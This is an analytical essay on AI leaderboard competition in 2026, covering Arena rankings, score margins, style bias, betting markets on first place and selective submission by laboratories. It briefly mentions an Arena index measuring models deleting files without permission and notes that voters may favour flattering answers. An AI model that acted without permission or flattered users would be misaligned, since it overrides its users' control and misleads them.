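Laboratories also release models that have no chance of topping a general ranking. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as processing invoices that costs half as much as two of its other models. Meta released Muse Ember for repetitive tasks at $0.10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, which made it ineligible for Arena's list.

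These releases show that customers alone can be enough reason to release a model. They are weaker evidence about flagships, because a laboratory might time its cheap models for customers and its most powerful model for the ranking.

### High sales without a high rank

Sales do not seem to depend mainly on Arena's text list. In late November 2026, OpenAI had just reported to its investors a quarter with about $10 billion in revenue. But none of its models was in the list's top ten in the week of 9 to 15 November, according to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, or in the last week of the month, as IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows. Arena's own list of 22 November had no OpenAI model in the top fifteen.

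OpenAI did much better on other leaderboards. In mid-November it held the top five places for image generation, fifth and sixth for web development, and seventh, ninth and tenth for agents. By the end of the month it had four models in the web-development top ten. Companies that buy a model for programming have little reason to care which one people prefer for everyday chat.

Anthropic had higher reported revenue than OpenAI, and in mid-November its models held the first two places on both the web development and agent leaderboards. Rank and sales match fairly well on those leaderboards, as we would expect under the common-cause argument if good models both win votes and attract buyers.

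OpenAI's position shows that a company can sell a great deal without ranking high on the best-known leaderboard, but not that a high rank is worthless. OpenAI built up much of its customer base before November, and a higher rank might have brought it more new customers. Its revenue barely grew in October and November, although the reports attribute this to the model, not the ranking. Sales figures are also not evidence of what managers consider when they choose a release date.

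### How buyers choose

Business buyers consider several things besides a leaderboard score. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase in the AI Platform* describes a survey of 820 decision makers from the first half of 2026, in which the leading measures of success with AI were productivity, at 55%, and lower costs, at 51%. The analyst firm concludes that buyers are turning their attention to reliability, security and measurable value. However, the percentages concern how companies judge AI after buying it, and don't measure whether a leaderboard helped them decide which models to try.

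Price clearly affects how much people use a model. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. A laboratory whose model is slightly behind can win customers by charging less, without waiting for a better model.

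Open models processed more than half of Vercel's text in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. One likely reason is that developers send simple, repetitive work to cheap models and pay more for difficult work. They can learn more by testing models on their own tasks than from leaderboard votes on other people's prompts. Speed also matters, since a slow model may be useless in a product that has to answer immediately.

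Integration with a company's systems is harder to measure in a ranking. Lightcap said in December 2025 that OpenAI lacked tools that were both directed by employees and deeply connected to a company's systems, such as coding assistants with access to the company's code. The Wall Street Journal credits Anthropic's lead in sales partly to Claude Code, a product of this kind. A better model alone would not have given OpenAI such a product. Buyers may also reject a strong model for reasons unrelated to its answers. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that Anthropic discusses problems over the retention of customer data for its Fable models.

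### Ranking models by use

In April 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested ranking models by their usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models from many companies. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) quotes his argument that OpenRouter's customers have real tasks and their own private tests, and lose money if they choose badly, so their choices reflect both a model's ability and its cost. Karpathy thought that OpenRouter did not yet have enough users or enough variety, but that such a ranking could become very hard to game.

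Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model on OpenRouter that month, with 1.21 trillion tokens, but it ranked 20th on Chatbot Arena. Willison used it every day and had wondered why it ranked so low.

He also saw a weakness in the proposal, since a single large customer could change the ranking by switching models. A second problem is that "use" can mean the amount of text or the amount of money. On Vercel in August 2026, open models led by text, while Anthropic led by spending. A laboratory could climb a list based on text by cutting its price or giving a model away. One of the most used models on OpenRouter in April 2025 was a free version of DeepSeek V3.

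A usage ranking would probably still reward early release, because customers can't use an unreleased model, and a list of the past month's tokens counts fewer days of use for a model that came out last week. Usage can also shift quickly, as when use of one version of DeepSeek V3 rose by 711% in a month. But a new model would have to win over paying users before it reached the top, so a laboratory could not count on announcing first place on launch day. If the model was unreliable, developers could leave, and its rank would fall. A usage ranking would thus make the existing pressure from customers public, and might add a contest for first place.

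### Why a common cause is not enough

The common-cause argument explains why releases and high ranks would coincide even if leaderboards had no influence, but it does not show that they have none. If each of the four laboratories in the example tested for one week instead of two because it wanted to be first, the lead would still change every two and a half weeks, and sales would still rise with each good model. An observer would see the same pattern, although every model had half as much testing.

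A leaderboard can still shift a release date when the commercial stakes are large, though the shift is then more likely to be days than months. A laboratory that weighs the benefit of another week of testing against the sales it would lose will stop testing when the two are about equal. If it also expects to lose something by missing first place, it will stop a little earlier, even if that loss is small compared with its revenue.

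Customers and investors may also read the rankings. Willison wrote in 2025 that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. If he was right, some of the pressure this view attributes to investors comes from the Arena leaderboard and would weaken if the leaderboard closed.

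## What a narrow lead shows

In late November 2026, users would hardly have noticed the differences between the models near the top of Arena's text list, and the votes established only part of their order. Customers and investors still see one model in first place and another in second, but that order would be worth racing for if users could notice the difference, or at least if the votes could establish it.

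### The text list at the end of November 2026

The table shows Arena's top ten for 23 to 29 November, as IT之家 published it, and the model in 22nd place. The win rates are calculated from the score gaps. The last column applies Arena's rule for rank spreads to the intervals shown.

| Place | Model | Company | Score | Leader's expected win rate against it | Best place it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
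| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ±10 | – | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ±5 | 51.0% | 1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1512 ±8 | 52.2% | 1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 52.2% | 1 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 52.9% | 3 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 53.3% | 3 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 53.4% | 3 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1502 ±8 | 53.6% | 3 |
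| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1502 ±5 | 53.6% | 3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 53.7% | 4 |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1488 ±4 | 55.6% | 11 or lower |

A user who asked Carbon and Argon the same 100 questions would on average prefer Carbon's answer 51 times and Argon's 49 times. Kimi K3 ranks 21 places below the leader but would still beat it about 44 times out of 100.

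Four models could be first by Arena's rule. Muse Wonder is one of them by a single point, since its interval ends at 1518 and Carbon's begins at 1517. The votes separate the top two models from those in fifth to tenth place, and the top ten from Kimi K3 in 22nd, because the intervals do not overlap. They give little evidence of the order within each group.

Arena's rule is stricter than it needs to be. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, because one score is unlikely to be far too high while the other is far too low. If the errors are independent, the margin of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For Carbon and Muse Wonder that is √(100 + 36), or about 11.7 points, which is less than their gap of 15. Carbon is therefore probably ahead of Muse Wonder and, by the same test, of Neon. For Carbon and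 Argon, the margin of the difference is 11.2 points and the gap is only 7. On these figures alone, the chance that Carbon is the stronger model is about 89%. When Carbon first took the lead, in IT之家's list of 16 November, the gap was 4 points (a win rate of 50.6%) and the chance was about 76%.

The votes show fairly clearly that voters liked a Google model best, but less clearly which one. Meta's best model was 15 points behind Google's, and Anthropic's was 20 behind. The scores are closest among six Anthropic models, which are within six points of each other, but being close to its own older models doesn't put pressure on a company to beat a rival.

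### Ranks that move when little has changed

New models start with few votes, and their first scores can be too high. Argon scored 1525 ±9 in mid-October, on 4,892 votes. By the end of November it had 28,856 votes and a score of 1520. If Carbon's score also fell by five points, it would lead Argon by two. Carbon's vote count did not grow in the two weeks after its debut (4,273 at the start and 4,255 at the end), so its interval stayed at ±10. Arena would need about 9,600 votes on battles between these two models alone to show directly that a 51% win rate differs from 50%.

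Similarly, Claude Fable 5.2 led the web-development list in mid-November with 1838 ±21 points, 23 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, and IT之家 called this a clear advantage. After 944 more votes, Fable 5.2 had 1822 points and Opus 5.5 had 1820.

Lower in the rankings, models change places over even smaller score differences. Kimi K3 gained a point between 16 and 30 November but fell from 20th to 22nd as new models entered above it. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro lost three points and dropped five places in one week, IT之家 reported on 23 November. On the coding list in October, Claude Opus 5.5 climbed seven places in a week to fifth, according to IT之家 (2026). Its score was 1550 ±16, based on 1,444 votes, and every score in the top ten was within that interval.

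### A model of the contest

Whether a narrow lead matters to a laboratory depends on what it wants from a leaderboard. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) treat laboratories as competitors in a contest with several events, such as mathematics, coding and writing. Each laboratory decides how much to invest in each event, and a production function, which can differ between laboratories, turns that investment into ability. A laboratory's payoff is its average win rate against its rivals, weighted by event, minus the cost of the investment.

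Two laboratories with the same production function can reach a stable outcome in which they invest identically and build models with the same strengths. Laboratories with different strengths can specialise. In one of the paper's examples, each of two laboratories is four times as productive at one ability as at the other. Each invests only in its stronger ability, and neither would gain by changing.

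Raman and colleagues then model the contest over many periods. They prove that the gaps between laboratories shrink to zero if extra investment brings ever smaller gains and laboratories keep improving in proportion to how far behind they are. They do not claim that competition guarantees this. For example, a laboratory that has run out of ways it knows to improve its models' coding may stay behind.

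In the model, laboratories choose how much to invest but not when to publish, and they care about their win rate rather than their rank. Both omissions matter for release dates, and Raman and colleagues list the second as a limitation.

An example in their appendix shows why the difference between win rate and rank matters. Two laboratories compete on a single ability, and each unit of investment costs α. The chance of winning follows the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the difference in investment multiplied by τ, which sets how sharply the evaluation responds to a lead. When the laboratories are level, a small increase in investment raises the chance of winning at a rate of τ/4. If τ/4 is greater than α, each gains by investing slightly more than the other, so they cannot stay level. Nor can one of them keep investing nothing, because it would do better by investing twice as much as its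 rival, so the contest has no stable outcome.

A 7-point lead on Arena gives a model only one extra vote in a hundred, but any lead at all moves it from second place to first. A laboratory that wants votes therefore has little reason to chase a few points, while one that wants to announce first place is in something like the unstable contest.

### The evidence for crowding

Raman and colleagues also analysed Arena data from March 2024 to September 2026, covering 422 models from 59 organisations. They used the eight categories that Arena had scored throughout, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the average gap between the leader and the model in 10th place fell by 53%. The average gap to 20th place fell by 61%, and to 50th place by 66%.

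This crowding could come from companies entering more versions of the same model, as Anthropic's six places suggest. Raman and colleagues checked this by counting developers instead of models. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so more companies had come close. But 100 points is a wide band, and the leader can win up to 64% of its votes against models within it.

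The gap between first and tenth place has varied since. On 7 September 2026 the top ten were within 15 points of each other, with Claude Fable 5 first at 1507, according to IT之家. Google's Argon joined the list on 30 September, and by mid-October the gap was 31 points. At the end of November it was 26. One good model can widen the gap within weeks, even if the longer trend is towards smaller gaps.

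To see how developers catch up, Raman and colleagues looked at 106 times a developer's highest-rated model changed. For each category, they compared the size of the improvement with the developer's previous gap to its best rival. They controlled for the developer's usual performance in that category and for how much all developers improved in it that quarter. The coefficient was 0.48, so a developer 10 points further behind improved by 4.8 points more. The coefficient was positive for ten of the twelve developers with enough releases to study.

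| Test | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| All releases | 0.48 |
| Gap to the second-best rival instead of the best | 0.49 |
| Gap to the average of the top three | 0.52 |
| Releases in 2025 only | 0.46 |
| Releases in 2026 only | 0.85 |
| Two halves of the sample | 0.50 and 0.33 |
| Comparing categories within the same release | 0.95 |

Noise alone can produce such a result. If an old model's score is too low by bad luck, both the gap and the improvement when a new model replaces it look too large. Correcting for this lowered the main figure only from 0.487 to 0.480. Raman and colleagues also split 116,257 Arena votes at random into two halves and scored every model in each. Because the models are the same in both halves, any apparent catching up between them must be noise. The resulting coefficient was about 0.10, far below 0.48. The votes came from only four months of 2025 and three of the eight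 categories, so this check gives a rough size for the error.

A gap can be large because the developer is weak in a category or because its rival is strong, and Raman and colleagues estimated the two effects separately. The developer's own weakness predicted how good its next model would be, but the rival's strength did not (coefficient −0.08, standard error 0.12). If laboratories pushed hardest where a competitor had just pulled ahead, the rival's strength should have predicted this too. The result doesn't show how quickly laboratories released their next models, though, and a laboratory could hurry its model out without making it any better.

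The authors warn that they have not shown that evaluation causes models to converge. Competition and model development change together, and their data cannot separate the two. Laboratories could reach similar performance by copying each other's methods or buying the same chips, even if none of them paid attention to Arena.

### Whether users care about the gaps

Raman and colleagues matched Arena's scores with traffic on OpenRouter from January 2025 to September 2026. They could match 213 of the 408 models on OpenRouter, and those 213 had processed about 71% of the tokens. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of all the tokens, so people tend to use models that rank well. But 150 points is a wide gap, at which a model loses 70% of its votes against the leader, and Arena's whole top 30 lay within 45 points in late November. The finding therefore does not show whether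 people prefer the first model to the fifth.

Use also spread across more models and developers as the scores drew closer. The effective number of models is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares, so four models with a quarter of the traffic each would give 4, and one model with nearly all of it would give close to 1. Between January 2025 and August 2026, this number rose 2.4-fold for models and 2.7-fold for developers. This fits a market in which many models are good enough and customers choose among them by price, speed or particular strengths. However, OpenRouter is only part of the market, and software picks the model automatically for some of its traffic.

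In the last week of November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion of OpenRouter's 252 trillion tokens, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*. That 40% share limits how widely usage can be spread, so the effective number of models cannot be much above six. DeepSeek's model had led OpenRouter for six weeks without ranking in the top 30 of Arena's text list.

### What votes reward besides ability

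A few points can also come from a model's writing style. *Does style matter?* (2024), by Arena's founders at LMSYS, examines why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so a model with good presentation can beat one with better content.

Style control tries to separate an answer's style from its substance. For each vote, LMSYS divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length. This gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520, where readers would hardly notice the difference. LMSYS did the same for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. It then normalised these four figures and added them to the regression, which gives each a coefficient for how much it helps an answer win.

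Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, apparently because long answers contain more lists. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual for normalised figures, a model whose answers were always one unit longer than its opponents' would gain about 43 points, more than the gap between first and 22nd place in November 2026.

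Some models moved a long way when LMSYS switched the control on. Several models could share a place in the ranking of the time:

| Model | Place without style control | Place with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

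Of the 20 models compared, five kept their places and the other 15 moved one to 12 places. The leader stayed first overall, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied it on the harder prompts. These figures are from August 2024, and the models of late 2026 may differ more or less in style.

The correction can also take away too much. A model that works through a problem step by step writes longer answers that are more often correct, and the regression cannot separate the effect of length from that of correctness. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. The correction also does not account for flattery. Voters may prefer an answer that praises their idea or agrees with their opinion, and such an answer can be short and unformatted. With a lead of 7 points at the top, a slight change in tone could be enough for a laboratory to gain or lose first place, if voters responded to it.

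### Other lists have other leaders

The overall text list is the default view on Arena, but Arena also offers filters for particular kinds of prompt, including those from experts and from certain occupations. In the last week of November, different companies led different lists:

| List | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1527 ±10 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 1520 ±5 |
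| Web development | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 1822 ±15 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 1820 ±11 |
| Agents | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 27.4% ±3.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 19.1% ±2.1 |
| Images | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI), 1430 ±5 | GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst (OpenAI), 1414 ±7 |
| Use on OpenRouter | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 100 trillion tokens | Hy4 Flash (Tencent), 26.6 trillion tokens |

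Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could all truthfully announce a first place in the same week. The leads for agents and images are much clearer than those for text and web development, so not every list has a narrow lead at the top.

A model can do very well on one list and badly on another. In mid-October, Argon was first for text and first in the text list's coding category. It was ninth on the web-development list, 135 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, so it would lose about 68% of its votes against that model. It was seventh for agents, according to IT之家 (2026). That month Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which measures failures such as deleting files without permission. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest of 27 models on it.

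Raman and colleagues found that some of these differences last. In their data, Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic were stronger at following instructions and at long prompts. Of the 104 strengths and weaknesses the researchers tracked by developer and category, 29 kept the same direction in every quarter. A user with a particular task can learn more from the category that matches it than from the overall list, and Arena itself writes that combined leaderboards "obscure key performance differences".

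Composite test scores can be as close as votes. According to HeadTopics' *Classement IA*, the top five places were statistically tied in a 30 November ranking by the French site Frandroid that draws on results from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis.

### An arbitrary prize that is easy to win

One could read a narrow lead as a reason for laboratories to relax. If the top four models are nearly equal, their order depends partly on luck, on the style of their answers and on the leaderboard used. A model that is truly 5 points weaker than the leader will still score higher about a quarter of the time if both scores have a margin of ±10 points. A laboratory that knows this learns little from being second, and its customers would hardly notice if it took another month to reach first place.

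The same numbers can also be a reason to hurry. Meta needed 16 points to pass Carbon at the end of November, and Anthropic needed 21. Either company could do so with a model that beats its own previous best about 53% of the time, which might take only a modest update instead of a new generation. Luck also helps, especially when a laboratory enters several versions. Rivals can take the lead back just as easily, so a company with a small improvement ready has a reason to release it before its rivals release theirs.

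Which effect is stronger depends on how the people who reward first place read the leaderboard. If they look only at the ranking, a lead of a few points benefits a laboratory as much as a lead of a hundred points and is far easier to get, but it brings almost no benefit if they look at the confidence intervals.

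## What first place is worth to a laboratory

Journalists, customers, investors and people who bet on rankings can reward a laboratory for first place. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, write that consumers, investors and technology companies already treat such rankings as credible and economically relevant. They cite one source for each group and do not measure the effect.

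### Headlines

When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, it claimed first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 59. PYMNTS put the rank in its headline, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, although the article describes cybersecurity as the model's biggest advance. The article also covers OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which had an error rate of 16.7% on one of OpenAI's internal benchmarks, down from 53.6% for its predecessor. A first-place rank is easier for readers to understand than that improvement, which they cannot judge without knowing the test.

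PYMNTS also writes that OpenAI "answered" Google by halving the price of its mid-tier model. By the article's own dates, OpenAI released Terra on 26 October, two days before Google announced Carbon. OpenAI may have anticipated Google's announcement, but press claims that one laboratory responded to another's rank are worth checking against the dates.

A model can get into the news from well below first place. IT之家 reports on Arena's lists every week, and its highlight on 30 November was ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, which had entered the image list in 11th place. The model had 1296 points, 134 fewer than the leader, so it would lose about 68% of the votes between the two. IT之家 noted that it was the highest-ranked Chinese model on the list. A laboratory still gets some of the publicity of first place when a journalist finds a smaller group that its model leads. The same report says to treat scores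 within the margin of error as ties, yet it gives Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder separate places on the text list although their scores are equal.

These individual articles show that a rank can produce a headline, but they don't show how many readers then tried the model or how much coverage it would have had without the rank.

Companies also pay for Arena's evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by late June. Anthropic took in about $100 million every half day in the third quarter. Arena's customers can use the results to improve their models, so the service's revenue does not show what they would pay for a higher place.

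### Customers

A high rank can win customers through buyers' guides. The *AI Barometer* (2026) from TechCentral, a South African news site, used Arena's text leaderboard to compare models for everyday chat in the first week of July. Claude Fable 5 led with 1509 points, and Anthropic's models held the top five places. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came next with 1486 points and would be expected to win about 47% of votes against Claude Fable 5.

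TechCentral said any of the top ten models would do for casual use, because only about 30 points separated them. For businesses that build on the models, it recommended sixth-placed Gemini as the best value, at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. In this case the ranking helped Gemini at least as much as the leader. If many buyers choose this way, a laboratory gains more by climbing from 30th place to sixth than from second to first.

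DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led usage on OpenRouter without ranking high on Arena's text list, which fits this reading. A direct test would be to track a model's usage in the week it lost first place. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the new leader also takes customers just by being available.

First place might also help a laboratory recruit. Hays and colleagues mention that AI researchers use rankings to see which development methods look promising, and some may want to work at the laboratories that developed those methods. Any such effect would be hard to separate from the effects of pay, computing power and general reputation. Someone choosing an employer for several years also has little reason to care which laboratory is a few points ahead that month.

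### Investors

Share prices react to new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the US firms most and least exposed to AI around 29 releases from the leading laboratories and 36 from others. It estimates what the shares would have earned without each release from their returns 250 to 30 trading days earlier. In the version that adjusts only for the overall market, the most exposed firms did better by 0.7% to 1.2% around the leading laboratories' releases, depending on the number of days counted.

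That is the value of a release to AI-related firms as a group. If first place moved money from one laboratory's shareholders to another's, both companies could be in that group, and the gain and loss would partly cancel. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) tracks share prices, US Treasury yields and expected inflation from 15 days before each release. It compares releases of open and closed models, so it does not measure the effect of rank either.

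A release and a change of rank often fall on the same day, as they did for GPT-5, so their effects on share prices are hard to tell apart. To separate them, researchers could compare share prices after a model narrowly took first place with prices after a model narrowly missed it. When two models are only a few points apart, chance decides much of their order, so the models would be about equally good and any difference in the reaction would come mostly from the rank.

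There are few cases, though. Epoch AI counted 17 leaders of its index up to June 2026. Several came from OpenAI, which has no publicly traded shares, and Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until November. Suppose all 17 had come from listed companies whose shares typically move 2% a day for other reasons (an assumed figure). The average reaction would then have a standard error of 2/√17, or about 0.5%, so the true effect would have to be about 1% to stand out. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 1% is $15 billion. First place could therefore be worth billions of dollars to shareholders, and a study of this size could still miss it.

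### Bets on first place

People bet on Arena's ranking on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 23 cents implies a chance of about 23%.

Both exchanges use Arena's text list with style control switched off. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives the rules for December 2026, and they match Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the exchange's own contract terms, on the points that the two share:

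| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| A contract names | A company | A single model |
| Time of the check (New York) | Noon on 31 December | 10 a.m. on 31 December |
| Order decided by | Rank | Rank (UB) |
| First tie-break | Arena score, including unrounded values | Arena score |
| Second tie-break | Alphabetical order of companies | Number of votes |
| Third tie-break | – | Earlier release |

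Rank (UB) is the best place in a model's rank spread, so several models can share first place. This never changes the winner, although it seems to account for uncertainty. The model with the highest score always has a best place of 1, because no other model's whole interval can lie above its own. It then wins the first tie-break, unless another model has the same score.

Polymarket's rules for January and February 2026 broke tied scores alphabetically, without any other tiebreaker, so Google would beat Meta. Two equally good models, each with a margin of error of ±10 points, will show the same whole-number score about 6% of the time.

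Switching off style control also means that the contracts reward style as well as content. On 24 November, DeFi Rate listed Carbon at 1539 points and Argon at 1528, a lead of 11. IT之家's list for that week showed a lead of 7, and the missing style correction probably explains most of the difference.

Because betting markets check the leaderboard at a fixed hour, a model's release date can matter to bettors. If Arena lists a new leader at 11 a.m. on the last day of the month, Polymarket's result changes and Kalshi's does not. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and Arena added it the same day, but Anthropic still won Polymarket's September contract. Either Argon was listed after Polymarket's noon cutoff or its first score was too low. A company that timed its launches for bettors would have released the model earlier.

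The company that wins also changes much less often than the leading model. Google won every month on Polymarket from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won again in October. That is two changes in 15 monthly checks, which miss any shorter leads in between. A company already in first place gains nothing in this contest by releasing a better model, unless a rival is about to overtake it.

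### What the trading volume measures

Traders appear to bet large sums on the ranking. Polymarket's volume was $36.3 million in December 2025, $29.0 million in January 2026 and $22.5 million in February, according to DeFi Rate, which takes its figures from the exchanges' data feeds. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*, from a separate tracker, gives the same total for January. By October the volume had fallen to $4.2 million. The November contracts on both exchanges together had drawn about $1.95 million by 24 November.

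Much of the trading was on companies with almost no chance of winning. The February and November figures below come from Accrue as well, and those for the end of 2025 from PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*:

| Market | Total volume | Most-traded company | Its share of the total | Did it win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $7.5 million | Mistral, $2.7 million | 36% | No |
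| End of 2025 | $31.1 million | Microsoft, $8.7 million | 28% | No |
| January 2026 | $29.0 million | Meituan, $7.5 million | 26% | No |
| February 2026 | $22.5 million | Google, $4.1 million | 18% | No |

In January, contracts on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also makes AI models, and the French laboratory Mistral together accounted for half of all trading. The contract on Google, which won, accounted for only 6%.

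One innocent explanation is that a bet against Meituan was almost certain to win. A trader who buys such a contract for 99.8 cents and collects $1 at the end of the month earns a tiny but nearly safe return, so the trade is only worthwhile with large sums. A less innocent one is wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy. Fortune reported in October 2024 that researchers had found extensive wash trading on Polymarket, though in its market on the US presidential election.

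Volume also depends on how a tracker counts it. Struct shows a trade of 12.03 shares on a contract for the end of 2026, which its *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November* does not cover. The buyer of "yes" paid 14 cents and the buyer of "no" paid $11.90, so a tracker could count the trade as 14 cents, $11.90 or $12.03. DeFi Rate's table uses the face value of $1 per contract for Kalshi and the exchange's own total for Polymarket, so adding the two gives only a rough figure.

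The typical stake is small. Struct counts 1,302 traders and $514,000 of volume on xAI's contract for November 2025, or about $395 per trader. The laboratories receive none of this money and at most get attention, since the odds become news. The Deep View's newsletter article *Prediction markets* used Kalshi's odds to describe how opinions of the laboratories had changed during 2025. Grok reached 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3, ahead of ChatGPT and Gemini. In August 2026, *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), in the Brazilian sports publication Lance, explained the same kind of odds as a championship table. The odds then gave Claude a 66% chance of finishing the year on top.

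A launch that does not take first place hardly changes a laboratory's odds of winning the month. Meta's chance of winning October rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released Muse Wonder, according to 商傳媒's *AI模型競賽白熱化* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

### Inside information

Employees of a laboratory could profit from these markets even though their employer doesn't, because they may know when a model will come out and how well it has done in tests. At Meta's October price of 3.5 cents, $1,000 would have bought about 28,600 contracts, which would have paid about $28,600 if Meta had come first. Kalshi sets a position accountability level of $25,000 per contract for each member. On US exchanges, exceeding such a level normally triggers scrutiny, but the level is not a strict limit on the bet.

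OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report relayed in Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The company did not disclose the trades, so it is unclear whether they concerned a ranking. The analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around events at OpenAI, including the launches of GPT-5 and Sora. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI presented its browser. This pattern suggests inside knowledge but doesn't prove it.

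Hively (2026) reports in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* that US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading in June 2026. The employee had won over $1 million on Polymarket, and the case apparently involved data about searches, not AI models.

None of these cases shows anyone changing a release date to win a bet. A laboratory has no reason to, because the possible winnings are trivial next to its revenue. An individual with some influence over the date might have a reason, particularly if a delay of a few days would push the launch past a month-end check. People can profit from a delay as well as from a hurried release, because they can also bet against their own company.

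### First place or a good place

Hays and colleagues assume that only first place counts. In their model, a laboratory gives each list L a weight ν(L), with the weights adding up to 1. Its payoff is the sum of the weights of the lists on which one of its models comes first. If a laboratory gives 0.6 to the overall list, 0.3 to the web development list and 0.1 to a list of open models, it gets 0.3 for leading only in web development. It gets nothing if it comes second on all three.

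Laboratories routinely submit models that cannot win overall, such as the open models that OpenAI released in August 2025. This fits a contest for first place on the smaller lists as well as the overall one, although customer demand can also explain such releases.

Betting markets come closest to the assumption that only first place matters. Second place pays nothing in the main contract, and Kalshi's last tie-break favours the earlier release. Robinhood, a US broker, offered a contract called *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* People also bet on second place, but the volume was $2.6 million for November 2025, about a third of that on first place, and $2.0 million for December, about an eighteenth, according to Accrue. The first-place totals include trades on companies with almost no chance of winning, so these ratios exaggerate the difference in interest.

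The press also favours the leader, but journalists can credit the best Chinese model or the best newcomer. Customers mostly seem to want a good enough model at an acceptable price, and they can take a place in the top ten as a sign that a model is good enough. Investors respond to new models from the leading laboratories, but nobody has separated the value of coming first from the value of having a good model to sell.

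Apart from the benefits of having a good model, a laboratory mainly gains publicity from ranking first. That publicity is probably greatest at launch, when journalists are already writing about the model, so the laboratory gains less from staying first afterwards.

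## Testing many variants and publishing the best

A company that wants to announce first place at launch can build a better model, or it can make several variants of the model it has, collect votes on all of them in private and publish only the best score. The second practice is known as selective submission. If it works, reaching first place takes less effort than it seems to, and a company can try for it more often.

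There is disagreement about how many points a laboratory can gain this way and whether the points last. A model's high rank will fall as new votes come in if it came from lucky votes, but it will last if voters really prefer the model, whether or not the model is better at anything else.

### Private tests before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), later presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, makes the main accusation. It draws on about two million battles between 243 models from 42 organisations. Its experiments used models from Cohere, which competes on Arena, and this is one reason to check the paper's claims against Arena's reply.

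Arena does not publish its private tests, so the researchers used a script to look for them. From January to March 2025, it started about 150 battles a day on the site and asked both anonymous models in each battle who had trained them. The researchers identified 64 unreleased models in 5,864 battles. Meta had 27 of these in the weeks before it launched Llama 4, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had 16 more on Arena's list for models that read images. The researchers found none from a university.

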